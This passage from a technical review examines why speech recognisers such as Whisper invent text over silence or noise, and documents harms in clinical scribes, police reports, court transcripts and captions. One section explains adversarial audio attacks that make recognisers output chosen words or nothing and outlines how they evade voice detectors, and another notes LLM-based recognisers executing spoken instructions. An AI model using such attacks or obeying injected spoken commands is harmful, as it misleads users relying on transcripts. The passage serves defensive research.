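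The examples without speech may have had errors too. With 680,000 hours of audio, the team presumably relied on the transcripts and treated any segment without subtitles as one without speech. Music with a closing subtitle would then count as speech, and a conversation that the captioner skipped would count as silence. Both errors would weaken the association between non-speech audio and the no-speech token.

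### A controlled experiment with wrong transcripts

Frieske and Shi tested what wrong transcripts do to a recogniser. They trained an encoder-decoder model on 104,014 audiobook utterances, about 364 hours. They then trained four more models with the same settings, each on this data plus 10,000 utterances with transcripts that did not belong to them. The four sets of mismatched pairs differed in what they repeated:

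| Extra training pairs | Main effect | WER on the easier test set |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 7.27% |
| Different recordings, each with a different wrong text | Invents new text, especially after a burst of noise | 8.47% |
| Different recordings, all with texts from a small repeated set | Copies the repeated texts | 16.78% |
| Repeated recordings, each time with a different wrong text | No clear change | 6.99% |
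| Ten mismatched pairs, repeated many times | Loops | 10.71% |

The patterns became clearer when the researchers doubled the number of mismatched utterances to 20,000.

The third row most closely resembles the case of "thanks for watching" paired with thousands of different soundtracks, and it produced the same symptom, a few sentences repeated many times. The model in the second row produced new text that was not simply copied from its training transcripts. Whisper does both, since Barański and colleagues found stock phrases and one-off texts in their large test.

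To provoke errors, Frieske and Shi put one second of loud random noise before each test utterance. The model trained on recordings paired with different wrong transcripts then hallucinated more, but the model trained without mismatched pairs did not. The noise was unfamiliar to both models, since both had trained on quiet audiobooks. Unfamiliar sound therefore did not cause hallucinations here unless the model had also trained on wrong transcripts.

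The experiment is limited evidence about Whisper. The models were small, the mismatched training recordings contained speech, and real speech followed the noise in every test. Hallucinations were also rare with 10,000 mismatched utterances, at 1% to 2% of outputs for most models and 8% for the one that copied repeated texts. The experiment does establish that wrong transcripts can produce both kinds of invented text.

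### The 30-second window and the text before it

Whisper's software pads any clip shorter than 30 seconds with digital silence, so a four-second clip of a jackhammer reaches the model followed by 26 seconds of zeros. The training segments were cut from longer recordings into 30-second pieces, so padding this long was probably uncommon in training. That may be one reason very short clips so often produce stock phrases, though the length experiment did not separate the effect of the padding from the effect of the sound being short.

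In longer recordings, one way an error can spread from one window to the next is through the timestamps. The decoder writes start and end times along with the text, and the software uses them to decide where the next window begins. If the decoder gives an invented sentence an end time after the next speaker has started, the next window can begin in the middle of real speech and miss the first words.

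The other way is through the transcript of the preceding segment, which the decoder sometimes received as context during training. Radford and colleagues hoped that the decoder would learn to use this text "to resolve ambiguous audio". Whisper's software also passes the text from one window to the next when it transcribes.

During a two-minute pause in a meeting, the decoder might write "thank you" in the first silent window, as in the toy example. In the next window, "thank you" is part of h, the text so far. Because thanks often follow thanks in subtitles, the probability of "thank" might rise from 0.35 to 0.60, even though the sound has not changed.

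The software has a safeguard against this. If the mean log-probability falls below −1 or the text is very repetitive, it tries again with a higher temperature, which makes the choice of tokens more random. At a temperature of 0.5 or more, it no longer supplies the earlier text. The "thank you" in the toy example has a high mean log-probability and is not repetitive, so the software would not try again.

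Leaving out the earlier text altogether would slightly increase errors on average. In Radford and colleagues' tests on seven collections of long recordings, supplying it lowered the average word error rate from 10.2% to 10.0%. The effect varied widely between collections, with the rate rising from 4.61% to 6.16% on one and falling from 19.4% to 18.1% on another.

### Would a recogniser without a decoder stay silent?

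If the text prior is the main cause of invented words, a recogniser that does not write text token by token should invent far fewer. Radford and colleagues suggested training a version of Whisper with CTC and no decoder, to find out how much of Whisper's performance comes from the decoder. Running that version on non-speech sound would also help test whether the text prior is the main cause.

A CTC recogniser learns to output nothing, labelled "blank", most of the time, even during speech, whereas an encoder-decoder system learns to output a word at nearly every step. Suppose a CTC recogniser labels one frame every 80 milliseconds, so that 30 seconds of speech make 375 frames. A transcript of thirty tokens needs as few as thirty non-blank frames, so more than 90% of the frames can be blank.

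Wang and colleagues compared the two designs on UrbanSound8K. Whisper large-v3 wrote at least one character for 99.97% of the clips, and Conformer-CTC, a recogniser from NVIDIA, for 13.52%. The gap fits the explanation, but the two systems differ in more than their design:

- Whisper learned from web transcripts in many languages, and Conformer-CTC from English speech collections.
- Whisper large-v3 is also much larger.
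- Whisper can write punctuation, so it can fail this test with a single full stop. Conformer-CTC's vocabulary has no punctuation.

The vocabulary cannot explain most of the gap, because Borodin and colleagues found a similar gap when they counted only transcripts with letters. The training data and the size remain possible causes.

*OWSM-CTC* (Peng, Shakeel and colleagues, 2024) offers a fairer comparison. OWSM is an open project that imitates Whisper's training with public data. Its encoder-decoder model, OWSM v3.1, and its CTC model, OWSM-CTC, each have about a billion parameters and were trained on the same 180,000 hours of audio. Their average word error rates on English speech are similar, at 7.7% and 7.9% respectively.

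In a test on random noise clips of 5, 10 and 20 seconds, OWSM v3.1 wrote "thank you" twice and "(Applause)" once, which look like the closing subtitles of a recorded talk. Whisper large-v3 wrote "Fjell", "Fusilet" and "Rekordverk". OWSM-CTC produced little more than punctuation.

Three noise clips are far too few for a hallucination rate. The evidence on loops is much stronger, although it comes from speech translation. Across 286,000 spoken test items, the researchers counted every output in which a string of up to ten characters appeared at least five times in a row:

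| Model | Outputs with a loop | Share |
|---|---|---|
| OWSM v3.1, greedy decoding | 2,448 | 0.86% |
| OWSM v3.1, beam search | 630 | 0.22% |
| OWSM-CTC | 3 | 0.001% |

The two models have the same size and training data, so the difference in loops almost certainly comes from their design. OWSM v3.1 also learned to write time markers and used shorter frames, but neither is likely to cause an 800-fold difference.

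The text prior also has benefits. Peng and colleagues note that OWSM-CTC sometimes makes spelling or grammar mistakes because it has no language model to correct them.

Transducers have a text prior, as Whisper does, but they also have a blank for every frame. In the tests described earlier, the Conformer transducer and AssemblyAI's commercial Universal-1 wrote text for far fewer non-speech clips than Whisper did. This suggests that the text prior alone does not cause the invented text, and that the blank may be the part of the design that matters most.

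The more likely cause is therefore a text prior combined with a decoder that has rarely had to output nothing. But the blank does not always prevent invented words, as the results for HuBERT-large and the Emformer transducer on music showed.

### Recognisers with a language model inside

A strong text prior does not force a recogniser to write something every time. Recognisers built on large language models have an even stronger prior, because the language model was trained on far more text than any collection of subtitles contains, yet Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR wrote text for about a quarter of the files in the noise test reported earlier. No test on the same clips shows whether they do better than Whisper.

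The language model's connection to the sound may matter more than its strength. *Probing and Mitigating Hallucinations in Speech-augmented Language Models for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) describes a recogniser that combines an encoder from Whisper large-v2 with a small language model of 135 million parameters. The researchers trained it on 100 hours of audiobooks and tested it on speech. Without CTC components or extra connections between the language model and the sound, the recogniser had a hallucination error rate of 52.01%. When it lacked only one CTC component, a gate, the rate was 14.67%.

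These percentages refer to errors on real speech, so they cannot be compared with hallucination rates on noise. The two versions also differ in several components, which makes it hard to credit the improvement to CTC alone.

Language models also bring new kinds of error. *Likelihood-Constrained Acoustic Reranking for Training-Free Hallucination Mitigation in LLM-Based ASR* (2026) examined four recognisers that use them. It found unsupported repetition, unwanted translation, large deletions, and cases in which the system carried out a spoken instruction instead of writing it down. Text models learn to follow instructions, so in this last case too, behaviour learned from text seems to override the sound.

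Encoder-decoder systems are still used alongside these newer ones, and some developers now publish their own measurements. NVIDIA's *Canary 180M Flash*, which describes a small encoder-decoder recogniser, reports that the model writes 91.52 characters per minute on 48 hours of MUSAN recordings. That is around fifteen words a minute, perhaps a tenth of normal speaking speed. A few long loops could account for much of this text, so the figure does not show what share of the clips produced any.

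### Google's Chirp and Chirp 2

Comparable rates for current commercial services are scarce, but *Comparing GCP's Chirp & Chirp 2 ASR Models* tests two versions of Google's recogniser on television news. The GDELT Project, which monitors news media around the world, found over six months that Chirp 2 often filled its transcripts with repeated text, while the older Chirp did not.

The published example is a three-minute clip from Belarusian television, most of it a montage of images and on-screen text over music. The first Chirp skipped the music and transcribed the spoken parts. For the music, Chirp 2 wrote the Russian for "I don't know that" dozens of times in a row, then "I can't" dozens of times. It also left out the first words of a later sentence that the first Chirp had transcribed.

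The first Chirp is based on Google's Universal Speech Model, which, according to Peng and colleagues, uses CTC or a transducer. It writes nothing during music, as the explanation predicts for such a design. The comparison cannot show why Chirp 2 behaves differently, because its training data, size, decoding settings and design may all have changed. But it does show that a newer recogniser can be worse at ignoring non-speech audio than the one it replaces.

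### Does unfamiliar sound make it worse?

A second possible explanation, which does not depend on wrong subtitles, is that recognisers invent text whenever the sound is very different from their training data, because the encoder's vectors then give the decoder little information. Atwany, Waheed and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on about 20 recognisers in *Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift*. They sampled 1,000 examples from each of several collections of recorded speech, such as meetings, medical conversations and air traffic control.

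To measure how far a collection lies from LibriSpeech, they compared the average internal vectors for the two sets of recordings, layer by layer:

shift = (1/L) × Σ ‖ average vector for LibriSpeech − average vector for the other collection ‖²

The sum runs over all L layers. The researchers then used the language model GPT-4o mini to compare each output with the correct transcript and classify whether it was a hallucination. Their hallucination error rate is the share of outputs classified as hallucinations. The increase in this rate from LibriSpeech to the other collections correlated strongly with the shift (coefficient 0.91).

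In one recording made in a home, the speaker said "ripped ocean jumper", and Whisper large-v3 transcribed it as "Thank you." The stock phrase that Whisper writes for noise can also replace real speech.

The table gives the word error rate followed by the hallucination error rate, both in percent, for five of the recognisers:

| Recogniser | Design | LibriSpeech | Meetings | Home recordings | Air traffic control |
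|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v3 | Encoder-decoder | 2.2 / 0.3 | 23.4 / 10.1 | 32.4 / 15.8 | 65.3 / 17.6 |
| SeamlessM4T large | Encoder-decoder | 3.4 / 0.5 | 63.7 / 46.2 | 58.9 / 34.6 | 76.6 / 62.3 |
| wav2vec2-large (English) | CTC | 6.5 / 0.0 | 53.0 / 22.7 | 64.0 / 18.6 | 63.0 / 19.6 |
| HuBERT-large | CTC | 2.2 / 0.1 | 44.4 / 29.5 | 58.5 / 14.3 | 50.0 / 11.0 |
| Qwen2-Audio-7B | Language model | 2.0 / 0.7 | 35.7 / 14.9 | 36.3 / 15.6 | 44.8 / 35.7 |

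Atwany and colleagues conclude that the CTC systems hallucinate less relative to their other errors. In absolute terms the advantage is much less clear. HuBERT-large has a hallucination error rate of 29.5% on meetings, almost three times that of Whisper large-v3. Part of this difference may be due to the judge, GPT-4o mini, since badly garbled words can look like invented ones. GPT-4o mini agreed with a human annotator on 60% of a set of difficult outputs, and two humans agreed with each other on 71%.

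The correlation also has more than one possible cause. The collections furthest from LibriSpeech are often the hardest to understand, because of distant microphones, noise or unusual vocabulary. Word error rates also rise with the shift, and that correlation is only slightly weaker. The study therefore shows that hallucinations become more common as speech gets less like audiobooks, but not that unfamiliarity causes them. It also used only recordings that contain speech.

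Both explanations can be true. Wrong subtitles better explain "thanks for watching" over music, which must be common in web videos, while unfamiliarity more naturally explains "Fjell" after random noise, which few videos contain. If unfamiliarity were the whole problem, more recordings of noise would help even with imperfect labels. But if wrong subtitles are an important cause, more web data of the same kind could make the system produce such phrases more often.

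### Can a model inherit the fault from Whisper?

Developers often train new recognisers on an older model's transcripts because human transcripts are expensive. This is a form of distillation, in which the older model is called the teacher and the new one the student. Whisper is a popular teacher. Distil-Whisper, a smaller and faster version, was trained on Whisper's transcripts, as was Kotoba-Whisper for Japanese. NVIDIA used Whisper to transcribe much of Granary, a collection of speech in 25 European languages.

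The student can learn the teacher's invented text along with its correct transcripts, so developers filter the transcripts before training. Distil-Whisper's developers kept only transcripts that passed a check based on word error rate, and NVIDIA's process for Granary has a step that removes hallucinations.

Zolkepli argues that filtering does not solve the problem. If Whisper writes "thank you for watching" over music, the filter deletes that example. This keeps the student from learning the wrong text, but does not teach it to return nothing, because nobody replaces the deleted text with an empty transcript. Most speech collections also contain only the parts of recordings where somebody is talking. The student may therefore see hardly any training examples whose correct transcript is empty.

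This argument is right about the missing examples, but it applies to any recogniser trained only on speech, whoever wrote the transcripts. To inherit a fault specific to Whisper, the student would also have to pick up Whisper's preference for certain phrases. It could do so from invented text that the filter misses, or from its starting weights if the developers copy them from the teacher, as they did for Distil-Whisper. Zolkepli did not test any of these students on non-speech audio.

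The indirect evidence is mixed. Atwany and colleagues found that the distilled version of large-v2 had a lower hallucination error rate than its teacher, large-v2, on six of thirteen collections, a higher rate on six, and the same rate on one. The averages were close, at 12.0% for the distilled model and 11.7% for the teacher, but the rates on individual collections could differ widely. The distilled model's rate was 29.6% against the teacher's 19.6% on air traffic control, and 11.2% against 15.8% on meetings. All of these recordings contain speech. Wang and colleagues mention that Distil-Whisper's developers found it less prone to hallucination than Whisper on long recordings.

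Shared phrases are another clue that a recogniser may have learned its invented text from Whisper. In the test on earnings calls described earlier, NVIDIA's Canary and Parakeet recognisers invented "you", "okay" and "thank you", just as Whisper did. These expressions are so common in English that the models could have learned them independently. A subtitle credit that appeared first in Whisper's output and then in that of a model trained on Whisper's transcripts would be stronger evidence.

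According to Peng and colleagues, the training data for large-v3 also include machine-made transcripts, with four million hours of audio transcribed by a model and one million hours of labelled audio. Yet in Zolkepli's tests, large-v3 wrote words for fewer non-speech clips than large-v2 did. Either training on machine-made transcripts did not make the problem worse overall, or other changes offset the effect.

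In *Canary-1B-v2 & Parakeet-TDT-0.6B-v3*, Sekoyan, Koluguri and colleagues (2025) describe adding 36,000 hours of non-speech audio with empty transcripts to the training data for NVIDIA's Canary-1B-v2, about 2% of the total. They wanted to reduce hallucinations, especially those "potentially inherited from Whisper-based pseudo-labeling". Much of the audio came from recordings that the filters for Granary had removed. Adding it was a precaution that would be useful whether or not the fault came from Whisper.

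Inheritance through filtered transcripts is plausible, but none of these studies tested it directly. Demonstrating it would require training two otherwise identical students on the same recordings, one with Whisper's filtered transcripts and one with human transcripts, and then testing both on non-speech sound.

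## What harm has invented text done, and can it be caused on purpose?

The most detailed study of harmful invented text used recordings of speech rather than noise. In spring 2023, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (*Careless Whisper*, 2024) sent 13,140 short clips to OpenAI's online Whisper service. They confirmed invented phrases or sentences in 187 clips (1.4%) and judged 38% of the transcripts with invented text to be harmful or concerning.

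The clips came from AphasiaBank, a research collection of interviews with people who have aphasia and a control group without it. Aphasia is a language disorder that follows brain injuries such as strokes. The 437 participants talked about their lives, retold fairy tales and described pictures. Each clip held about one sentence and lasted ten seconds on average.

Every clip therefore contained speech, often with gaps. The 1.4% is the hallucination rate for these clips with Whisper as OpenAI ran it in 2023, not a rate for non-speech audio.

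The researchers looked for invented text by transcribing every clip twice, in April and in May. They picked out clips whose two transcripts differed by several tokens and contained more than the person had said, and checked these by hand. One speaker said only "pick the bread and peanut butter". The first transcript added text about softened butter in a mixing bowl, and the second added text about egg wash.

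This method misses text that Whisper invented identically both times. Stock phrases such as "thanks for watching" are the most likely to repeat, so the study probably undercounts them. But it counted a clip if either transcript contained invented text. Of the 26,280 individual transcripts, 312 (1.2%) did.

### What counted as harmful

The researchers sorted the harmful text into three categories, each with three kinds:

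| Category | Share of the 312 transcripts | Kind | Example of what Whisper added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 19% | Injury or death | A "blood-soaked stroller" in a story about rescuing a cat |
| | | Sexual innuendo | A sexual remark in a similar story |
| | | Stereotypes | "extremely barbaric", about a family waving from a truck |
| Inaccurate associations | 13% | Names and places | A Chicago street, after a description of a deck |
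| | | Relationships | "That's my daughter" |
| | | Health | A worker in "critical shock" |
| False authority | 8% | Video presenters | A promise of the full story next week |
| | | Thanks | "Thank you for watching!" |
| | | Links | A referral to the website of FEMA, the US disaster agency |

The shares add up to more than 38% because some transcripts fell into more than one category.

"Harmful" here means that the text could do damage if someone relied on it. The study did not track how any transcript was used, and the categories vary widely in severity. A false remark about a patient's health could affect treatment, while most readers would recognise "Thank you for watching!" as a mistake. The remaining 62% of the transcripts had other invented text, including loops.

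### Pauses and aphasia

Whisper invented text for 1.7% of the clips from speakers with aphasia and 1.2% of those from the control group. The gap remained when the researchers compared groups matched on age, education and other characteristics (1.8% against 1.1%).

Pauses are one likely reason. A voice activity detector found no speech in 41% of the recorded time for speakers with aphasia, against 15% for the control group. Within each group, though, clips with invented text had only slightly more time without speech than the other clips. The figures were 42.4% and 40.6% for speakers with aphasia, and 16.2% and 15.4% for the control group.

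The researchers also fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how much each factor changes the odds of invented text when the others stay the same. Its coefficients allow a rough breakdown of the gap between the groups:

- The extra 26 percentage points of non-vocal time multiply the odds by e^(0.951 × 0.26) ≈ 1.28.
- Having aphasia multiplies them by e^0.368 ≈ 1.44, although the evidence for this factor is weak.
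- Speakers with aphasia said about 12 words per clip instead of 16, which multiplies the odds by e^(−0.056 × 4) ≈ 0.80.

Together these come to about 1.5, close to the observed ratio of 1.4. Pauses therefore seem to explain only part of the gap. Something else about the speech of people with aphasia, perhaps unclear words or broken-off sentences, may also matter. Removing only the pauses might leave these speakers with a higher rate than others.

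### From one sentence to a whole interview

A rate of 1% per sentence sounds low, but most transcripts have many sentences. The linguist Mark Liberman made the calculation for 100 segments in Language Log's *Psychotic Whisper*:

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

At that rate, only 37% of 100-sentence interviews would be free of invented text. For speakers with aphasia, the paper's rate of 1.7% gives 18%. Liberman arrived at about 15% because he used a rate of 1.9%.

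The calculation assumes that errors in different segments are independent. A commenter on the post, Kenny, doubted this because some recordings have much more noise than others. Kenny guessed that about 90% of interviews are nearly free of errors and the other 10% have errors in nearly a tenth of their segments. The average error rate would still be about 1%, but roughly 90% of interviews would be clean instead of 37%.

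Both versions predict about one invention per 100 sentences overall, but they differ in whether many transcripts have one error each or a few have many. If the errors cluster in noisy recordings, an editor can focus on checking those.

### Did the problem go away?

In December 2023, Koenecke and colleagues sent the 187 clips to Whisper again. Only 12 still produced invented text, nine of them from speakers with aphasia. Chance cannot explain most of the improvement. Some was expected because the researchers had chosen clips that had failed at least once, but the published totals imply that 125 of the 187 had failed in both spring runs. The researchers credit an update to Whisper in late November. In a random sample of 250 clips from the full set, one produced new invented text.

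They also ran the 187 clips through services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and RevAI, and found no comparable inventions. They concluded that hallucination was then a problem specific to OpenAI. The test could not support that conclusion, because it used only clips on which Whisper had failed and so excluded any on which only another service would fail. Later tests, described above, found invented text from many other recognisers, though often much less of it.

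### Hospitals

In October 2024, the Associated Press published Burke and Schellmann's investigation, *OpenAI's transcription tool hallucinates more than any other, experts say* (2024). Schellmann also co-wrote *Careless Whisper*, so the two sources are not fully independent.

Several people who worked with Whisper gave the reporters figures much higher than 1%. A researcher studying public meetings found invented text in eight of every ten transcripts inspected, and a developer found it in nearly all of 26,000. These figures count whole transcripts, so the rate per sentence could still be low. The article does not describe how these people identified the errors.

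The investigation focused mainly on medicine. More than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems were using a Whisper-based tool from the company Nabla, which transcribes and summarises consultations. Nabla estimated that the tool had handled seven million visits. OpenAI advised against using Whisper in "decision-making contexts". Nabla said that it knew about the hallucinations and was working to reduce them, and that clinicians had to edit and approve each note.

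Nabla's tool also deleted the original audio, for data safety. A clinician who later doubted a sentence could not check whether anyone had said it, and an investigator could not find out whether an error came from a pause, a misheard word or the summary. The article's examples from research recordings include an invented drug, "hyperactivated antibiotics", but the article does not document an injured patient.

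These tools, known as AI scribes or ambient voice technology, usually work in two steps. A recogniser transcribes the speech, and a language model turns the transcript into a clinical note. Either step can add something nobody said, but most of the evidence since 2024 concerns only the finished note.

The clearest figures come from Canada. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) reviewed the tests behind the province's list of approved scribes. The procurement agency, Supply Ontario, gave every vendor the same two simulated consultations, and medical professionals assessed the resulting notes. Among the 20 approved systems:

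- Nine made up information. Some notes reported "no masses found" or anxiety that nobody had mentioned, and others proposed blood tests or therapy.
- Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed.
- Seventeen left out key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two tests.

Accuracy made up only 4% of a vendor's possible score, with no minimum, so a system could have scored zero on it and still been approved. Vendors also produced their notes offline, which would have let them run a recording several times and submit the best result.

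The evaluators judged the notes rather than the transcripts, so the audit doesn't show which errors came from the recogniser and which from the summariser. "No masses found" is a routine phrase in examination notes, so it seems more likely that a language model added it to complete a familiar format than that a recogniser produced it from silence. The wrong drugs could have come from misheard names.

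According to Canadian HR Reporter's *AI systems for Ontario doctors hallucinate*, the responsible minister, Stephen Crawford, replied that the errors occurred in testing, not in appointments. The consultant Will Falk objected that the tests were several years old and that newer systems are better, according to Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026). The list of approved vendors took effect in April 2025. Neither reply shows that the approved products no longer make these errors.

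*AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes cases from actual care collected by Healthwatch, the patient watchdog in England. One scribe dropped the word "null" from the result "null demyelination", so the patient was told of nerve damage that the test had not found. Another replaced a drug with a similarly named one. A third wrote that a doctor had told a patient to continue taking Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed.

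The first two cases are an omission and a substitution, not invented text. The Prozac note was invented, but the account doesn't link it to a pause or a noise, and the invention could equally have come from the summarising model.

The Ontario audit cited England as an example of stricter control because guidance from April 2025 told health organisations to use only scribes registered as Class I medical devices. NHS England has since announced new guidance from the UK medicines regulator in a letter of 29 July 2026, *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026). Some products that only transcribe, summarise, draft letters or suggest codes for a clinician to review do not count as medical devices, but products intended to support diagnosis or treatment still do. The letter makes users of both kinds of product responsible for checking the output before they rely on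 it.

A week later, HTN's *Investigation launches into use of ambient voice technology in hospitals* (2026) reported that England's health safety investigator, HSSIB, was looking into these tools. HSSIB's *The use of Ambient Voice Technology in hospitals* says that adoption is speeding up before anyone fully understands the risks, and that routes for reporting AI-related incidents are immature. The small number of documented injuries is therefore weak evidence that the tools are safe. HSSIB expects to publish its findings in summer 2027.

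### Police reports, court transcripts and captions

In December 2025, police in Heber City, Utah, received an AI-written incident report in which an officer had turned into a frog. Axios' *How AI turned a Utah police officer into a frog* (2026) explains that the officer's body camera had picked up Disney's *The Princess and the Frog*, which was playing at the scene. In FOX 13 News' *How Utah police departments are using AI to keep streets safer*, a sergeant said the department learned from the episode how important it is to correct such reports.

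An account in the AI Incident Database describes a very similar report, but with "Harry Potter" as the film on television. It may be another account of the same event. Heber City was testing two report-writing products at the time, Code Four and Axon's Draft One, and it is unclear from the accounts which one wrote the frog report.

In either version, the error began with background speech, and a language model then treated a film's plot as part of the incident. The recogniser may have transcribed the dialogue perfectly. A filter for non-speech audio would have let the dialogue through because it was speech. Preventing this error requires knowing who is speaking, or whether a voice comes from a loudspeaker.

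The errors in an Indiana court transcript had a different cause. In July 2026, the state's Court of Appeals complained that the trial transcript contained misspelt names, typing errors that changed the meaning of testimony, and passages attributed to the wrong people. For example, the prosecution's closing argument appeared under the trial court's name. The case concerned a fatal drug overdose, according to 404 Media's *A Court Reporter Submitted AI-Generated Errors in Official Court Transcript, Judge Says*.

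The court suspected generative AI. Liberman disagreed in Language Log's *"Generative AI" != speech-to-text, diarization etc* (2026), arguing that the errors almost certainly came from a speech recogniser and from software that works out who said what. The court reporter then failed to correct the draft. None of the errors the court described was a sentence invented during silence.

More legal transcripts may soon come from recognisers. According to ABA Journal's *Texas Supreme Court clears way for AI deposition transcripts* (2026), the Texas Supreme Court ruled on 4 December 2026 that state law does not require certified court reporters to prepare transcripts of depositions, the sworn interviews lawyers conduct before a trial. Witnesses often pause before they answer, and an invented "okay" or "I'm sorry" in the pause could look like an admission.

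Captions expose readers to invented text most directly. Christian Vogler, who is deaf and directs a technology programme at Gallaudet University, told Burke and Schellmann that deaf and hard-of-hearing people cannot pick out fabrications hidden in the rest of the text. A hearing viewer can notice when a caption appears over music with no voice. Burke and Schellmann's article gives no specific case of a caption causing harm.

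### Voice assistants that wake up by mistake

A voice assistant runs a small detector that starts recording when it detects the assistant's name. In a false wake-up, the detector reacts although nobody addressed the device. This is not hallucination in the sense used here, because the detector makes a yes-or-no decision and writes no transcript, but it raises the same question of what the sound was.

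Most documented cases involve speech. Schönherr, Golla and colleagues (2020), in *Unacceptable, Where Is My Privacy?*, played television programmes and other recordings to smart speakers and found more than a thousand sequences that woke them. "Unacceptable" could wake Amazon's Alexa, and "a city" could wake Apple's Siri. Non-speech sound can also wake a voice assistant. A former Apple contractor told *The Guardian* in 2019 that Siri often mistook the sound of a zip for its trigger.

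The harm is a loss of privacy, since the device may send a private conversation to the company. Rejecting non-speech audio would stop the zip from activating the device, but it wouldn't stop "unacceptable" from doing so.

### Sound built to produce chosen words

Nobody intended the errors described so far. Researchers have also built sounds that a recogniser transcribes as words the researchers chose, although people hear only noise, music or a different sentence. These sounds are called adversarial examples.

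In *Audio Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2018) altered recordings so slightly that they sounded almost the same, yet DeepSpeech, an open recogniser from Mozilla, transcribed them as phrases the researchers had chosen. The method worked on music as well as speech. The researchers had full access to the model and gave it the files directly, not through a loudspeaker and microphone. In *CommanderSong*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2018) hid commands in songs and showed that some still worked when played aloud.

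An adversarial sound differs from accidental hallucination because the words come from the sound rather than from the text prior. In the earlier fan example, the sound was equally good evidence for "thank" and "yes", and the text prior made "thank" 35 times as likely. Someone who adds ordinary noise to a recording can make such an error more likely but cannot choose the words. An adversarial sound changes the acoustic evidence. If the model scores the sound as more than 35 times better evidence for "yes" than for "thank", it outputs "yes" despite that word's lower prior.

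A weaker text prior would not prevent the attack. Carlini and Wagner made DeepSpeech transcribe music as speech, even though it uses CTC rather than a decoder that writes from earlier text. The attack gives the model false evidence for letters, so it outputs them instead of CTC's blank symbol. For the same reason, a high confidence score would not show that a transcript is genuine.

A separate voice detector can stop attacks that use plain noise or instrumental music, provided it correctly finds no voice and discards the audio before the recogniser runs. But the detector is usually a neural network too, and an attacker who knows about it can try to deceive both it and the recogniser. Whisper's no-speech probability offers even less protection, because it comes from the same network that the attacker is already manipulating.

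If an attacker alters a recording that contains real speech, even a perfect speech detector will let it through, and the recogniser will write the attacker's sentence instead of the spoken one. Defending against this attack calls for a recogniser that is harder to mislead, or a comparison with a second recogniser that the attacker did not target.

An attacker can also try to make a recogniser return an empty transcript. Raina, Ma and colleagues (2024) showed in *Muting Whisper* that adding a short sound could make Whisper return nothing for more than 97% of speech samples. A filter against non-speech audio cannot fix this, because the recogniser has left out real speech.

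## How did earlier recognisers reject sounds outside their vocabulary?

Designers of most 1980s recognisers assumed that a recording contained only vocabulary words and silence. Lee, Rabiner and Wilpon, in *Speech recognition employing key word modeling and non-key word modeling*, a patent application first filed in 1989, describe a telephone trial that contradicted this assumption. AT&T asked callers in Hayward, California, to choose among five kinds of operator-assisted call by saying a single command, such as "collect" or "operator". Only 65% of callers said a command on its own. Another 17% surrounded it with extra speech, as in "Um? Gee, ok I'd like to place a calling-card call".

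Coughs and slamming doors broke the same assumption. Engineers responded by giving the recogniser explicit models of the sounds it should ignore.

### Why a door slam becomes a word

A hidden Markov recogniser searches for the most probable path through the states of its models, but only among the paths its network allows. If the network contains only vocabulary words and silence, the recogniser has to label a door slam as a word or as silence.

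Silence would be the better label for a slam, but the silence model was trained on quiet background sound, so the loud burst at the start of a slam is extremely improbable under that model. Spoken words contain loud frames, and a "t" or "p" starts with a small burst. A word such as "two" may therefore fit the slam better than silence does, even if the fit is poor.

Suppose the slam has 20 loud frames, each with a log probability of −12 under silence and −9 under "two". The differences add up to 60, so the sound is about 10²⁶ times as probable under "two" as under silence, which is too large a ratio for any realistic prior probability of silence to outweigh.

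A simple loudness threshold removes only faint sounds. *Modelling Non-verbal Sounds for Speech Recognition* (Ward, 1989) found that, in recordings of people using a recogniser in an office, any noise loud enough to pass the threshold came out as words, even when nobody was speaking.

### Models for coughs, clicks and slams

Ward, at Carnegie Mellon University, added 14 "noise words" to the university's recogniser, Sphinx, for sounds such as a cough, a sneeze, a door slam and a ringing phone. Each noise word consisted of a single new sound unit with its own hidden Markov model. The training transcripts marked where the noises occurred, so the ordinary training procedure could fit the new models along with the old ones. During recognition, a noise word could follow any other word, and an utterance could consist of noise alone. Ward removed the noise words from the output before scoring it.

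The main test used 7,185 utterances from seven people who operated a spreadsheet by voice. Their microphones were close to the mouth and the system listened continuously. The table shows the share of utterances with at least one error:

| Utterance | Without noise words | With noise words |
|---|---|---|
| Noise only | 81.4% | 3.8% |
| Words and noise | 47.2% | 26.9% |
| Words only | 22.1% | 20.1% |

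For noise-only utterances, an error meant that the system output a real word, so the first row is a hallucination rate. Ward's totals imply roughly 280 of these utterances, and the number that produced words fell from about 225 to about 10.

The test favoured the noise models, because their training data included 416 noisy utterances from five of the seven test speakers, recorded with the same kind of microphone. The original Sphinx had trained only on read speech, which may explain why the new version also did slightly better on utterances without noise. Ward does not give a false rejection rate, but the noise words probably replaced few real commands, since replacing many would have raised the error rate in the last row.

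A second test used names and addresses that people spelled aloud. The word error rate on noisy utterances fell from 33.9% to 20.9%. The system told speakers when to talk, so there were no noise-only recordings to reject.

Conversations between people contain more of these sounds. In *Acoustic and Language Modeling of Human and Nonhuman Noises* (1995), Schultz and Rogina worked with recorded dialogues in which two people arranged a meeting. Noises made up about a fifth of the transcribed words, with breathing the most frequent. The transcripts distinguished 37 kinds of noise, most of them too rare to train a model on, so the researchers merged them into ten classes, including a "garbage" class for broken-off words.

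They also tested whether the language model should predict noises. When a noise could occur anywhere without penalty, as in Ward's system, word errors fell by 6.8% relative to a recogniser without noise models. When the language model gave each noise a probability based on its context, word errors fell by 10.9%. The second method can use the fact that breathing and key clicks are more common at the start and end of an utterance.

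The number of noise classes mattered too. One model for all noises reduced word errors by 10%, ten models by 14% and six models by 17%. A single model has the most training data but has to cover very different sounds. The 17% is probably somewhat optimistic, because Schultz and Rogina compared the variants on the test recordings rather than on separate ones. The results were also erratic, with seven classes doing worse than one.

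Schultz and Rogina found that noise models seldom replaced short words such as "a" or "the", which was a common objection to using them. Only about an eighth of the errors involving noise models were confusions between a noise and a word. The rest were missing noises, extra noises, or one noise in place of another, none of which affects a transcript once the noise words are removed.

### Filler models for everything else

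A list of noises cannot cover everything callers say or do, so the recogniser that Lee and colleagues describe also has a filler model, which they call a sink model. It covers extra words as well as noise.

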